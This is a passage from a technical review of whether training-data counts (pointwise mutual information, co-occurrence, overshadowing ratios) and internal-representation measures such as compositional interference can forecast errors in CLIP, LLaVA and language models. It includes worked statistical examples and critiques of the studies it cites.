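Qu and Xie also report a bias towards "yes". For questions whose correct answer was "yes", they recalculated PMI from the question alone and found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when this PMI was higher (r = 0.77). They take this to mean that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" to familiar combinations of concepts, whatever the image contains.

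The evidence for that reading is incomplete, because a model that simply recognised familiar combinations better would also answer "yes" more often when "yes" is right. Questions where the right answer is "no" are more revealing. For example, the model could be asked whether there is a fork beside a plate when there is only a plate. If the bias is real, false "yes" answers should become more common as PMI rises. This forecast is useful to test because it predicts errors on combinations that would seem safe based on a simple count.

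### Using one dataset's counts for another model

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so Qu and Xie used LAION-400M counts for both versions of LLaVA. The two versions showed nearly the same pattern, apart from an overall shift in accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone auditing a model without access to its training data.

LAION-400M is an unusually close substitute for OpenAI's dataset, though. Its makers set out to imitate that dataset, and they used CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly. If guessable answers explain much of the correlation, almost any large collection of English captions might have worked as well, since "banana" and "yellow" would often appear together in any of them.

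The result also concerns averages over many questions. Two web crawls can contain similar broad associations but differ in whether a particular pair is missing. A public substitute can therefore support a forecast that a model will make more mistakes on unusual scenes, but it is weak evidence that one cell of a four-cell grid is empty.

### What a correlation of 0.97 means for a single image

The 14-point gap shows that a developer cannot use PMI to tell which images CLIP will get wrong, despite the correlation of 0.97. CLIP's answer to each image is either right or wrong, so if PMI had a correlation of 0.97 with the individual answers being right, CLIP would get nearly all the lowest-PMI images wrong and nearly all the highest-PMI images right. The gap would then be close to 100 points.

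Qu and Xie do not explain in their text how they calculated the correlation, but it must use the average accuracy of groups, or *bins*, of images with similar PMI. Udandarao and colleagues state that they averaged their own results within bins.

Suppose that accuracy rises evenly from 40% at the lowest PMI to 54% at the highest, and that someone sorts 200,000 images into 20 bins of 10,000. Chance moves the accuracy of each bin by only about half a point, so the bins lie almost on a straight line and their correlation is about 0.99. For single images, the correlation is the spread in the chance of success divided by the spread in the outcomes themselves:

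r = (0.14 / √12) / √(0.47 × 0.53) = 0.040 / 0.499 ≈ 0.08

Both correlations describe the same images. Averaging within bins removes the differences between images in the same bin, and those differences account for almost all the variation. A developer who flagged the 5% of images with the lowest PMI would catch about 5.6% of the errors, compared with 5% by flagging the same number at random.

The binned correlation also depends on how many images each bin holds. With 100 per bin, the same rise in accuracy would produce a correlation of about 0.63. The correlations in the table are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. For example, the yes/no questions have a higher correlation than the open-ended ones, but their gap is about a quarter as large.

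The accuracy gap between images with the most unusual concept pairs and those with the most usual ones is a better basis for a forecast. With a gap of 14 points, a model makes about 1,400 more errors on 10,000 images of the first kind than on 10,000 of the second. That difference is large for a company that processes many images, even though PMI barely helps predict whether the model will get any one image wrong.

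### Objects never seen together

Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on retrieval, which means finding the photograph in a collection that matches a given caption, or the caption that matches a given photograph. A search succeeded if the right item was among the top ten results. The photographs came from two standard collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K.

The main tests covered ten CLIP models, each trained on between 3 million and 400 million images. For each model, the researchers compared new combinations of familiar objects with combinations in its training data.

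When CLIP searched for photographs, it did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When it searched for captions, it did slightly worse on new combinations, though its performance was still high overall. In both tasks, success rose with the frequency of the individual objects in the training data.

The study combines the frequencies of several objects by taking their geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. An object with a million training images and one with 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 each. A single rare object therefore greatly lowers the predicted success.

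The study uses the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies because CLIP might recognize each object independently. In that case, if it can find a dog 90% of the time and a canoe 50% of the time, it should find both in a picture of a dog in a canoe about 45% of the time. The frequencies did predict success on new combinations, which is consistent with independence. But the study does not compare the geometric mean with other averages, so it offers only indirect support for the claim that the rarest object limits performance.

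Wiedemer and colleagues fitted their predictions to individual test items, which avoids the problem with bins. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes/no outcome, and every fit was statistically significant at the 1% level. This does not make single cases predictable, because with 5,000 items a correlation of only 0.04 would be significant at that level.

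The trend also held for an eleventh model, which was trained on 30 million generated images designed to cover diverse combinations of concepts. The researchers conclude that CLIP can separate objects and recombine them, and advise developers to balance how often each object occurs. On this view, counting single objects would be enough to forecast most recognition errors, and counting pairs as well would improve the forecast only slightly.

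### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as unusual. Two objects may never appear in the same caption, yet be no rarer together than expected by chance. If each appears in 1,000 of 3 million captions, the expected number of captions with both is only 0.33, so finding none is unsurprising. If each appears in 1 million of 400 million captions, the expected number is 2,500, and finding none would be remarkable. The retrieval study counts both cases as new combinations, but only the pair of common objects would have a very low PMI.

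That study also counts a photograph of three or more objects as new if they never all appeared together in the training data, even if every pair did. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine pairs within larger groups. Unmentioned background objects probably made some familiar combinations look new, too. These factors would make the study understate how much novelty hurts recognition when pairs are truly scarce.

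Classification and retrieval also differ in what the text describes, which could matter as much. In classification, the correct label names one object, while the image embedding reflects everything in the scene. In retrieval, the caption usually names several of the objects, so an object that is unusual in the scene becomes part of the match and can even make the image easier to find. For example, a collection of 5,000 photographs may contain dozens of kitchens but only one broom on a beach.

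Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* that many of CLIP's failures on combinations come from comparing one embedding of the whole image with one of the whole caption. When they instead matched regions of the image with segments of the caption, performance improved dramatically without changing CLIP's two networks. If the same applies to the buttered speaker, CLIP may have detected the speaker and still chosen "joystick" because of how it compares images with labels.

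The use of generated images is a weaker explanation. Qu and Xie also found a gap on real photographs with pasted objects and in the LLaVA tests. VQAv2 even takes its photographs from COCO, the source of one of the retrieval collections. However, everyday photographs rarely show combinations as odd as the muffin balanced on a rifle in GenPairs, so a test on them would include few of the pairs for which PMI predicts the most errors.

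The results seem to depend little on how strictly each study scored the answers. The retrieval results followed similar trends when the right item had to rank first, and the GenPairs correlation also appeared when CLIP had five guesses. But Wiedemer and colleagues do not quantify the effect of novelty, so it could still lower scores by a few points.

Both findings could therefore be correct. A direct test would use the same photographs for classification and retrieval, and check whether PMI improves predictions that already account for single-object frequencies. Neither study ran this test. For now, a forecaster should probably start with single-object counts, which have predicted success in both tasks, and add PMI when a model has to name one object in a scene with others.

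### More combinations or more images

If rare pairs cause errors, collecting more data of the same kind might fix them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by training networks from scratch on simple images, each with two labelled concepts, such as a colour and a shape. They varied the number of values for each concept (n) and the number of training combinations in which each value appeared (k).

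With k = 2, the training data covers 8 of the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, and 20 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes. The opening example, with Spanish code and English prose, has n = 2 and k = 1, because each language appears with only one kind of text.

Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the training data included more values and more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. Networks trained with little variety relied on spurious features, while those trained with a great deal of it developed additive internal representations, in which the representation of a red square was close to the sum of one part for "red" and another for "square".

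Additive representations make new combinations predictable by simple arithmetic:

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

A network with additive representations can place a red circle correctly after seeing only the other three combinations of two colours and two shapes. Uselis and colleagues prove that, for such a network, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation to the rest. For 1,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, that would be 2,000 combinations out of a million. But the proof assumes additive representations, and in the experiments these appeared only after training on much more varied data, so a developer cannot expect a model trained on just 2,000 combinations to generalise to the other 998,000.

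In the researchers' tests, CLIP and other pretrained models did better than chance on unseen combinations but made errors, which suggests that their representations are only partly additive. This would fit both sets of findings about CLIP, since a partly additive model could recombine most objects and still lose some accuracy on unusual pairs.

The experiments used images much simpler than ordinary photographs. The researchers also chose the version of each trained network that scored highest on the test data. This choice was deliberately generous, so the failures are more persuasive than the successes.

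Uselis and colleagues tabulated combinations of nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M and found no examples of most of them, even among 400 million captions. The missing combinations included plausible ones such as "melted apple". An auditor could therefore record how many different concepts each concept appears with, as well as how often it appears. A broom photographed 2,000 times in kitchens may be a greater risk than one photographed 500 times in 50 kinds of places, although none of these studies tested whether the number of co-occurring concepts predicts CLIP's errors.

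## Forecasting factual errors in language models

For a factual question, the relevant count is how often the subject and the answer appear together in the training data. When a language model completes "The capital of Canada is" from memory, the phrase "capital of" makes capital cities more likely, while "Canada" makes words that often appear near it, such as "Toronto", more likely. If the second influence is stronger, the model gives a wrong answer that appears with the subject more often than the correct one does, as GPT-J did when Kang and Choi asked it who owns Bell Labs.

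Researchers have better evidence that models do worse on rare facts than that counts can predict the specific wrong answer.

### Rare numbers and rare facts

The early studies tested models far weaker than current ones, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their methods are still useful. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-like models were better at simple arithmetic when the numbers were common in the training text. The rules of arithmetic are the same for every number, so a model that had fully learned them would not show this pattern.

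In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared a model's accuracy on factual questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. As with CLIP, these are averages within bins, so they are little help in predicting whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

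Pair counts mattered more here than for CLIP. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the separate counts of the subject and the answer no longer predicted accuracy.

Questions about rare facts might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Because those people were given the relevant Wikipedia text, the result shows that the questions were clear but not that the facts were easy to remember.

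A retraining experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web collection. They then chose trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which was about 30% of the data, and retrained the model. The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had many such documents before the deletion, and both models did poorly on questions that had only a few.

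However, the deletions removed statements of the facts as well as mere co-occurrences. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their method had matched to a question. Of these, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. The experiment therefore shows that a model needs relevant text to learn a fact, but not that it mistakes co-occurrence for truth.

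In the same study, rank correlations between document counts for the same facts in five text collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large English collection is usually rare in the others, so a public collection can support forecasts about rare facts when auditors cannot see a model's training data, at least for general knowledge.

### When the more common partner wins

Kang and Choi tested GPT-J and smaller related models on facts from 41 relations, such as "capital of" and "owned by", and examined their wrong answers. For comparison, they used a simple rule that needs no language model. From a list of answers that are each correct for some question about the same relation, the rule picks the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when it chose from the same list.

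The answer that appears most often with a question's subject in the training data is usually correct, so it is hard to tell whether a model knows a fact or is guessing from association. Only questions for which that answer is wrong can distinguish the two.

When GPT-J failed on a fact whose right answer almost never appeared with the subject in the training data, it preferred an answer that appeared with the subject more often 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of bias, because almost any wrong answer would have had a higher count than the right one. A fairer test would compare GPT-J's mistakes with wrong answers drawn at random from the same list of candidates. If its mistakes had much higher counts than the random answers, co-occurrence would predict its answers well.

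Fine-tuning did not remove the pattern. Kang and Choi fine-tuned models on a set of facts that excluded those with high co-occurrence counts. The models memorised the rare facts in that set but did no better on other rare facts. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu suggest this happens because models learning new facts from a limited amount of text tend to learn which words appear together instead of the facts themselves.

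According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the key names in a question and makes it rely too much on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training largely reversed these effects. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts should therefore retest old ones, especially those that could be confused with a more common fact.

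### Whether the counts cause the answers

Paris often appears with France because it is the capital of France, so a model that has learned this fact will give the same answer as one that relies only on how often the words appear together. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to distinguish factual knowledge from reliance on co-occurrence without retraining any models. Along with ordinary prompts, they wrote 194 prompts that change the relation but still call for the same type of answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that completes this with "France" is relying on co-occurrence rather than the meaning of the prompt.

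They then compared how often a model gives the subject's most frequent partner with how often it gives the runner-up in the same sentence. Because a pair's raw count could also affect the answer, they made the comparison within five bands of counts and averaged the results:

effect = Σ_c [P(model gives the top partner | c) − P(model gives the runner-up | c)] × P(c)

Here c is the band of shared-sentence counts, from at most one to more than 1,000. An effect of zero means being the most frequent partner makes no difference.

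The effect was 18.5 percentage points for the standard version of BERT and between 14 and 17 for four versions of ALBERT, a related model. It was close to zero for untrained networks and 0.2 for a hypothetical model that always answers correctly, so the method does not seem to create the effect. It was only 5.8 points for RoBERTa, which the researchers retrained on the same text. RoBERTa depended more on the wording of the prompt, with an effect of 16.6 points for the answer that appears most often with a given phrase, whatever the subject.

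The average hides large differences between relations. Across 25 retrained copies of BERT, the effect was almost zero for people's occupations but about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers. A forecaster should therefore estimate the effect separately for each kind of question.

These estimates are causal only if the analysis includes everything that influences both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested with their data. For example, an encyclopaedia may both repeat a capital's name often and state it in the first sentence of an article, and the model could be learning from that prominent position rather than from the repetition. Co-occurrence probably causes some wrong answers, but the size of the effect is less certain. The evidence also comes from small models that fill in blanks, which differ a lot from current chatbots.

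### The law of knowledge overshadowing

The law proposed by Zhang and colleagues goes further than ranking risky facts and gives an error rate. It concerns two groups of true statements that share some wording but have different answers. In one of their training sets, five statements about different events give the location as Dubai and one gives it as Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs here if the model answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event, even though its training data included the correct statement.

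Let A be the common answer, X the shared wording, a the words that mark a common case and b the words that mark the rare one. The relative hallucination rate is

R = P(A | X, b) / P(A | X, a)

R is the rate at which the model gives the common answer in cases where that answer is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives the common answer in cases where that answer is right. If these rates are 45% and 90%, R is 50%.

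Three quantities raise R. *Relative popularity*, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, so it is 5 in the Dubai example. *Relative length*, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "singer", one word out of seven, so L is 7. The third is model size, S, measured in parameters. Each has its own equation:

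R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The constant α sets how steeply R rises, and P_c is the popularity at which the line reaches zero. The other constants work the same way. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as many percentage points to R as going from 50:1 to 100:1. This relationship can hold only over a limited range, because the line eventually passes 100%.

To fit the equations, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, so they had exact counts and the models had no earlier knowledge. They varied the popularity ratio from 2:1 to 100:1, the length ratio from 1:1 to 100:1 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one variable at a time. The dataset was tiny by the standards of real training, though the paper gives its size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another.

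They explain the result as over-generalisation, in which the model learns to go straight from the shared wording to the common answer. In an earlier experiment that supports this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that stronger weight decay, a training setting that usually helps models generalise, also raised the rate of these errors. The 2025 paper adds a mathematical bound on the model's error for the common statements, and this bound shrinks as the number of those statements grows. The bound fits the direction of the trend, but it does not imply that the rate should follow a logarithm.

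### How well the law predicted new cases

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts about dates, places and other subjects, and compared their error rates with the rates predicted from the random-token models. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to forecasting 54% when the true rate is 50%. That would be impressive for a forecast made before fine-tuning.

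It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy came from the law alone, because the paper does not report the fitted constants. For the same Llama model over the same range of popularity, R ranged from roughly 30% to 60% on questions about dates and from roughly 50% to 90% on logical reasoning. A single curve in P could not match both, and the paper does not explain how the forecast was adjusted between tasks.

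Anyone who wants to use the law must therefore fit it again. The 2024 paper makes this possible, because it reports R for fine-tuned models at four levels of popularity. For Llama-2-7B on questions about where an event happened, R was 51.2% at 10:1, 59.4% at 25:1 and 67.8% at 50:1. The best straight line through these three points is

R = 27.3 + 23.6 × log₁₀(P)

In the law's notation, α is 23.6 and P_c is about 0.07. At 100:1, log₁₀(P) is 2, so the forecast is 27.3 + 47.2 = 74.5%, or 74.4% without rounding, which matches the measured rate of 74.4%.

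Such a close match was partly luck, as other cases from the same paper show:

| Model and question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | Forecast for 100:1 | Measured at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B, places** | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| **Llama-2-7B, dates** | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| **Mistral-7B, dates** | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 59.4% |
| **GPT-J, places** | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 61.7% | 76.0% |

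Across all five models in the paper and both kinds of question, forecasts made this way have an average relative error of about 10%. Assuming instead that the rate at 100:1 will equal the rate at 50:1 gives an error of about 19%, so the logarithm improves the forecasts. The largest misses, of up to 14 percentage points, were all underestimates. Forecasts matter most when the imbalance is extreme, and there the rate may rise faster than the logarithmic law predicts.

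The constants do not carry over well between settings. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models and reported rates of 88% to 100% on random-token statements at 100:1. For the models trained from scratch in the 2025 paper, the rates on such statements reached only about 60%. A developer would do better to fine-tune the model in question on small test sets at three or four ratios and extrapolate from the results.

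### The test on OLMo

Real training text is much messier than a set of statements with a known ratio. Zhang and colleagues looked for overshadowing in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text, Dolma, is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo named two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers report that Dolma has 431 mentions of the more common combination and none of the rarer one. When asked who was *not* a physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. In that case, the more common combination had 11,365 mentions and the rarer one had 7,265.

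The paper presents only five such prompts and no error rate over a larger sample. The popularity ratio is just 1.6:1 in the Einstein example and 22:1 in one about male nurses. OLMo got all five wrong, so the prompts show that overshadowing occurs in a model trained on ordinary text, but they cannot test the law's prediction that errors become more common as the ratio rises.

The count of zero may also be too low, because a document about Fei-Fei Li might describe her work in AI without using a phrase like "female AI scientist". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot accurately measure how often a piece of knowledge appears in large, noisy datasets. This is the main obstacle to using the law on a real model, because P is easy to define for Dubai and Istanbul but not for everything a web crawl implies about women in AI.

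A proper test would draw questions at random, count the competing answers and check whether the counts improve error predictions based on the model's own confidence. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. It counts how often short phrases from questions and answers appear in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, and uses the counts to predict false answers, both alone and together with the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

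Zhang and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training data. It deletes one word from the question and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change:

score(y) = log [ p(y | full question) / p(y | question without the word) ]

The check measures a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a possible answer and a word deleted from the question. If deleting "African" from a question about African machine-learning researchers barely changes the answer, something else in the question has probably overshadowed that word. Across the tests, the check was 18% to 53% accurate at predicting errors, compared with at most about 5% for asking the model whether it was confident. It is still too unreliable to use alone.

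### Larger models

Larger models get more rare facts right, yet under the law they also suffer more from overshadowing. Both can be true because R counts only one kind of mistake, giving the common answer when it is wrong. Suppose a small model gives the common answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, and that these rates are 100% and 40% for a large model. R is the second rate divided by the first, so it is 25% for the small model and 40% for the large one. But the small model might answer most of the remaining rare questions with nonsense while the large model answers them correctly.

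The evidence for a size effect is also weaker than for a popularity effect. The fitted line combines several model families, which differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the 2024 results on random-token statements at 100:1 were 95.8% for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest, with no steady trend in between.

In studies of ordinary questions, larger models consistently do better, but the gains are uneven. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) found that larger models improved mainly on popular facts and little on obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM to estimate that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor guide to newer models with better data and training. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of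 the field, concludes that failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge have persisted as average performance has improved. The safest forecast is that a larger model will make fewer errors overall, with the remaining ones still concentrated among rare facts.

### Reasoning and retrieval

Reasoning step by step can help a model detect that its first answer ignores part of the question. But in the 2025 overshadowing paper, it did not help on questions about dates, where accuracy went from 41.4% to 40.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 39.5% to 37.0% for Mistral-7B. These small models came out before developers began training models specifically to reason, so current models may do much better.

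Reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models which reason step by step can recognise their own false answers if they have learned enough about the subject, and that the share they caught rose with the amount they had learned. Self-checking is therefore likely to work better on an overshadowed fact that the model has learned than on one it has hardly seen.

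Retrieval addresses rarity more directly. The system searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that retrieval helped significantly with less popular facts. According to Kandpal and colleagues, a model needs much less training text about a fact when the search finds a relevant document, although the search works slightly less well for facts that few documents mention.

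The model must also use what the search finds. NQ-Swap tests this by replacing the answer in a document with a different name, then checking whether the model reports the new name. Llama-2-7B did so only 8.5% of the time, and 19.2% when it reasoned step by step. Newer models may follow documents more faithfully, but a developer should measure this before relying on retrieval to correct overshadowed facts. For a system with search, the forecast should also include the number of documents in the search collection that state the answer, because a fact that is rare in the training data may be easy to find there.

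## Comparing counts with what the model's internals show

A count of the training data gives the same forecast for every model trained on that data, even if the models make different mistakes. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, learned from the same sentence pairs but relied on different cues. To forecast a particular model's errors, researchers have started to examine how that model represents concepts internally.

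Those representations partly reflect the counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model recalling a fact gets from the subject, such as Miles Davis, to the answer, such as the trumpet. For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula reproduces this step for nearly every subject. In the OLMo models, the quality of the formula had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of the answers alone.

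Merullo and colleagues also went in the other direction, using the quality of these formulas to estimate roughly how often a term appeared in training. The method worked even on a model trained on different data from the one they had fitted it on. This could help an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data. But if the internals only reflected the counts, they would add nothing for an auditor who already had the data.

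### Adversarial Concept Search

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong without running it on them. They start from the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions. In theory, a perfect decoder could still tell them apart if only a few were active at once and there was no noise. Lu and colleagues argue that real models decode imperfectly and make more mistakes when the directions are close together.

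The method has four steps:

1. **Represent each concept.** Run the model on inputs that contain the concept and record its activations at one layer. For a word such as "jump", average them over many sentences. A language such as Spanish is too broad for one vector, so the researchers use the main directions in which activations vary across Spanish text.
2. **Subtract the cluster mean.** Activations also reflect features such as the prompt's format, which can swamp everything else. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, so they look almost identical. If the average for that format is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.
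3. **Measure the angles.** Take the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors and ignore its sign. The result is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way or in opposite ways.
4. **Compute compositional interference (CI).** For each vector, add up its cosines with the others and divide by the number of vectors. CI is the largest result:

CI = max_i (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

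Suppose a model represents "jump" as (1, 0, 0), "left" as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "twice" as (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.6 for "jump" and "left", 0.48 for "left" and "twice", and 0 for "jump" and "twice". Each word's cosines with the other two sum to 0.6 for "jump", 1.08 for "left" and 0.48 for "twice", so the CI of "jump left twice" is 1.08 / 3 = 0.36. The CI would be 0 if all three vectors were at right angles to each other.

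The highest possible CI is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.67 for three, so longer inputs can score higher simply because they contain more concepts. The method also needs some test results, because Lu and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on a tenth of the examples.

### Interference against counts on SCAN

Lu and colleagues compared CI directly with counts using SCAN, a synthetic language in which a command such as "jump left twice" translates into a sequence of actions. They trained small models from scratch on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands in SCAN's training set and tested them on new ones. For each test command, they calculated the average training frequency of its words, the average number of times pairs of its words appeared together in training, and its CI. They then correlated each score with whether the model translated the command correctly.

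The table shows four of the 13 settings and the median of all 13. A negative number means commands with higher scores had more errors.

| Model width | Share of commands in training | Word frequency | Co-occurrence | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | 4% | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| **64** | 4% | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| **32** | 16% | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| **8** | 80% | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
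| **Median of 13 settings** | | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

CI had the largest correlation in 11 of the 13 settings, and the table includes both exceptions. It also generally predicted errors among commands with the same number of concepts, so it was not just measuring length. But all the correlations are weak. Even −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in whether the model was right.

The comparison also somewhat favors CI, because the researchers could tune its layer but had nothing to tune for the counts. They used raw pair counts instead of pointwise mutual information (PMI). Since they tested each score separately, it is unclear whether counts would improve a forecast that already used CI.

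### Why frequent pairs had more errors

On SCAN, commands whose words often appeared together had slightly more errors. This is the opposite of the image results, where CLIP did worse on objects in unusual combinations. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the design of SCAN suggests two reasons.

Words such as "left" and "twice" can go with any action, so they appear in more commands than "jump" does, and pairs of them are especially common. They also make commands harder. For example, "jump around left thrice" has four words but calls for 24 actions. A high co-occurrence count may therefore indicate a long and difficult answer.

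SCAN also has only 13 words, so the models probably saw nearly every possible pair many times. The test commands were new because they arranged several familiar words in new ways, which pair counts cannot measure. In the image studies, however, some pairs never appeared in hundreds of millions of captions.

Repeating the comparison with PMI, among commands that require the same number of actions, would help test these explanations. Until then, the SCAN result is weak evidence against using counts to find rare pairs. It suggests, though, that a forecaster should check whether inputs with high counts are also longer or otherwise harder.

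### Same data, different errors

Lu and colleagues also trained copies of one SCAN model on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 75 that got less than 99% of the test commands right. They ranked the commands by CI separately for each copy. Then, for each copy, they ordered all 75 rankings from worst (1) to best (75) by how well each identified that copy's errors.

If the seed made no difference, a copy's own ranking would come 38th on average. Its actual average was 42.07, and a result that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of a model's errors therefore depend on its seed, and nobody could predict them from the data alone.

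The effect is small, since a copy's own ranking beat another copy's only about 55% of the time. The copies got 1.5% of commands wrong on average, which left few errors to predict. For models like these, CI measured in one copy would probably work almost as well for another.

Random seeds can matter far more when the training data fits more than one rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and proper nesting. Only strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, can show which rule a model has learned, and the training data had none. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On strings that distinguish the two rules, changing only the initial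 weights or the order of the data shifted accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow from its attention, which controls how much the model draws on each part of its input. In some models, part of the attention distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. The researchers looked for this pattern using only familiar strings. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with the pattern mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule lacked the pattern.

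A simpler predictor, which used only the number of layers and other training settings, did better on models set aside for testing, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.85 for the attention pattern. But for combinations of settings that were not in the data used to fit the predictor, the AUC from settings alone fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the AUC from the attention pattern was 0.73.

The pattern did not always cause the behaviour it predicted. When the researchers disabled attention in models with the more common version of the pattern, those models followed the nesting rule more often. An internal pattern can therefore help with forecasting even if removing it would make the problem worse.

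### Two-hop questions and PR-AUC

Lu and colleagues also tested CI on ordinary language models, using two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as "What year was the author of *1984* born?" They kept only questions for which Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when asked about each fact separately, so its errors came from combining them. They then computed CI from the model's activations on the two single-fact questions.

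They scored the resulting ranking by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. At any point in the ranking, which starts from the highest CI, *precision* is the share of questions so far that the model gets wrong, and *recall* is the share of all its errors found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model gets two of five questions wrong, and the ranking puts them first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83. On a large set of questions, a random ranking scores about the same as the error rate, here 0.40. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate.

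Llama got 78.4% of the two-hop questions wrong, so a random ranking would score about 0.784. CI scored 0.873, about 41% of the way from random to perfect. CI's correlation with accuracy was −0.855 across bins of questions but only −0.21 across individual questions. As with CLIP, it predicts group averages much better than individual errors.

Subtracting the cluster means was essential. Without that step, questions with higher CI had *fewer* errors, and PR-AUC fell to 0.778, slightly worse than random. Some groups of questions had both higher CI and better accuracy than others, which hid the opposite trend within each group. Badly chosen clusters could therefore reverse the forecast. Lu and colleagues first chose clusters by eye from plots of the activations. An automatic method also worked on two larger models, with a PR-AUC of 0.836 against a base of 0.786 for OLMo-7B, and 0.699 against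 0.603 for Qwen2.5-14B.

CI also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. For Llama-3.2-3B, it beat the base rate in all ten languages tested, with the largest gain in Dutch (0.419 against 0.219). For two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text. The researchers suggest that this model may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with a Chinese answer.

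None of these tests compared CI with co-occurrence counts, so the evidence that CI predicts better than counts comes only from SCAN. This gap is serious because counts of subjects and answers already help predict factual errors. Researchers could run the comparison on OLMo, since its training data is public.

### When overlap helps

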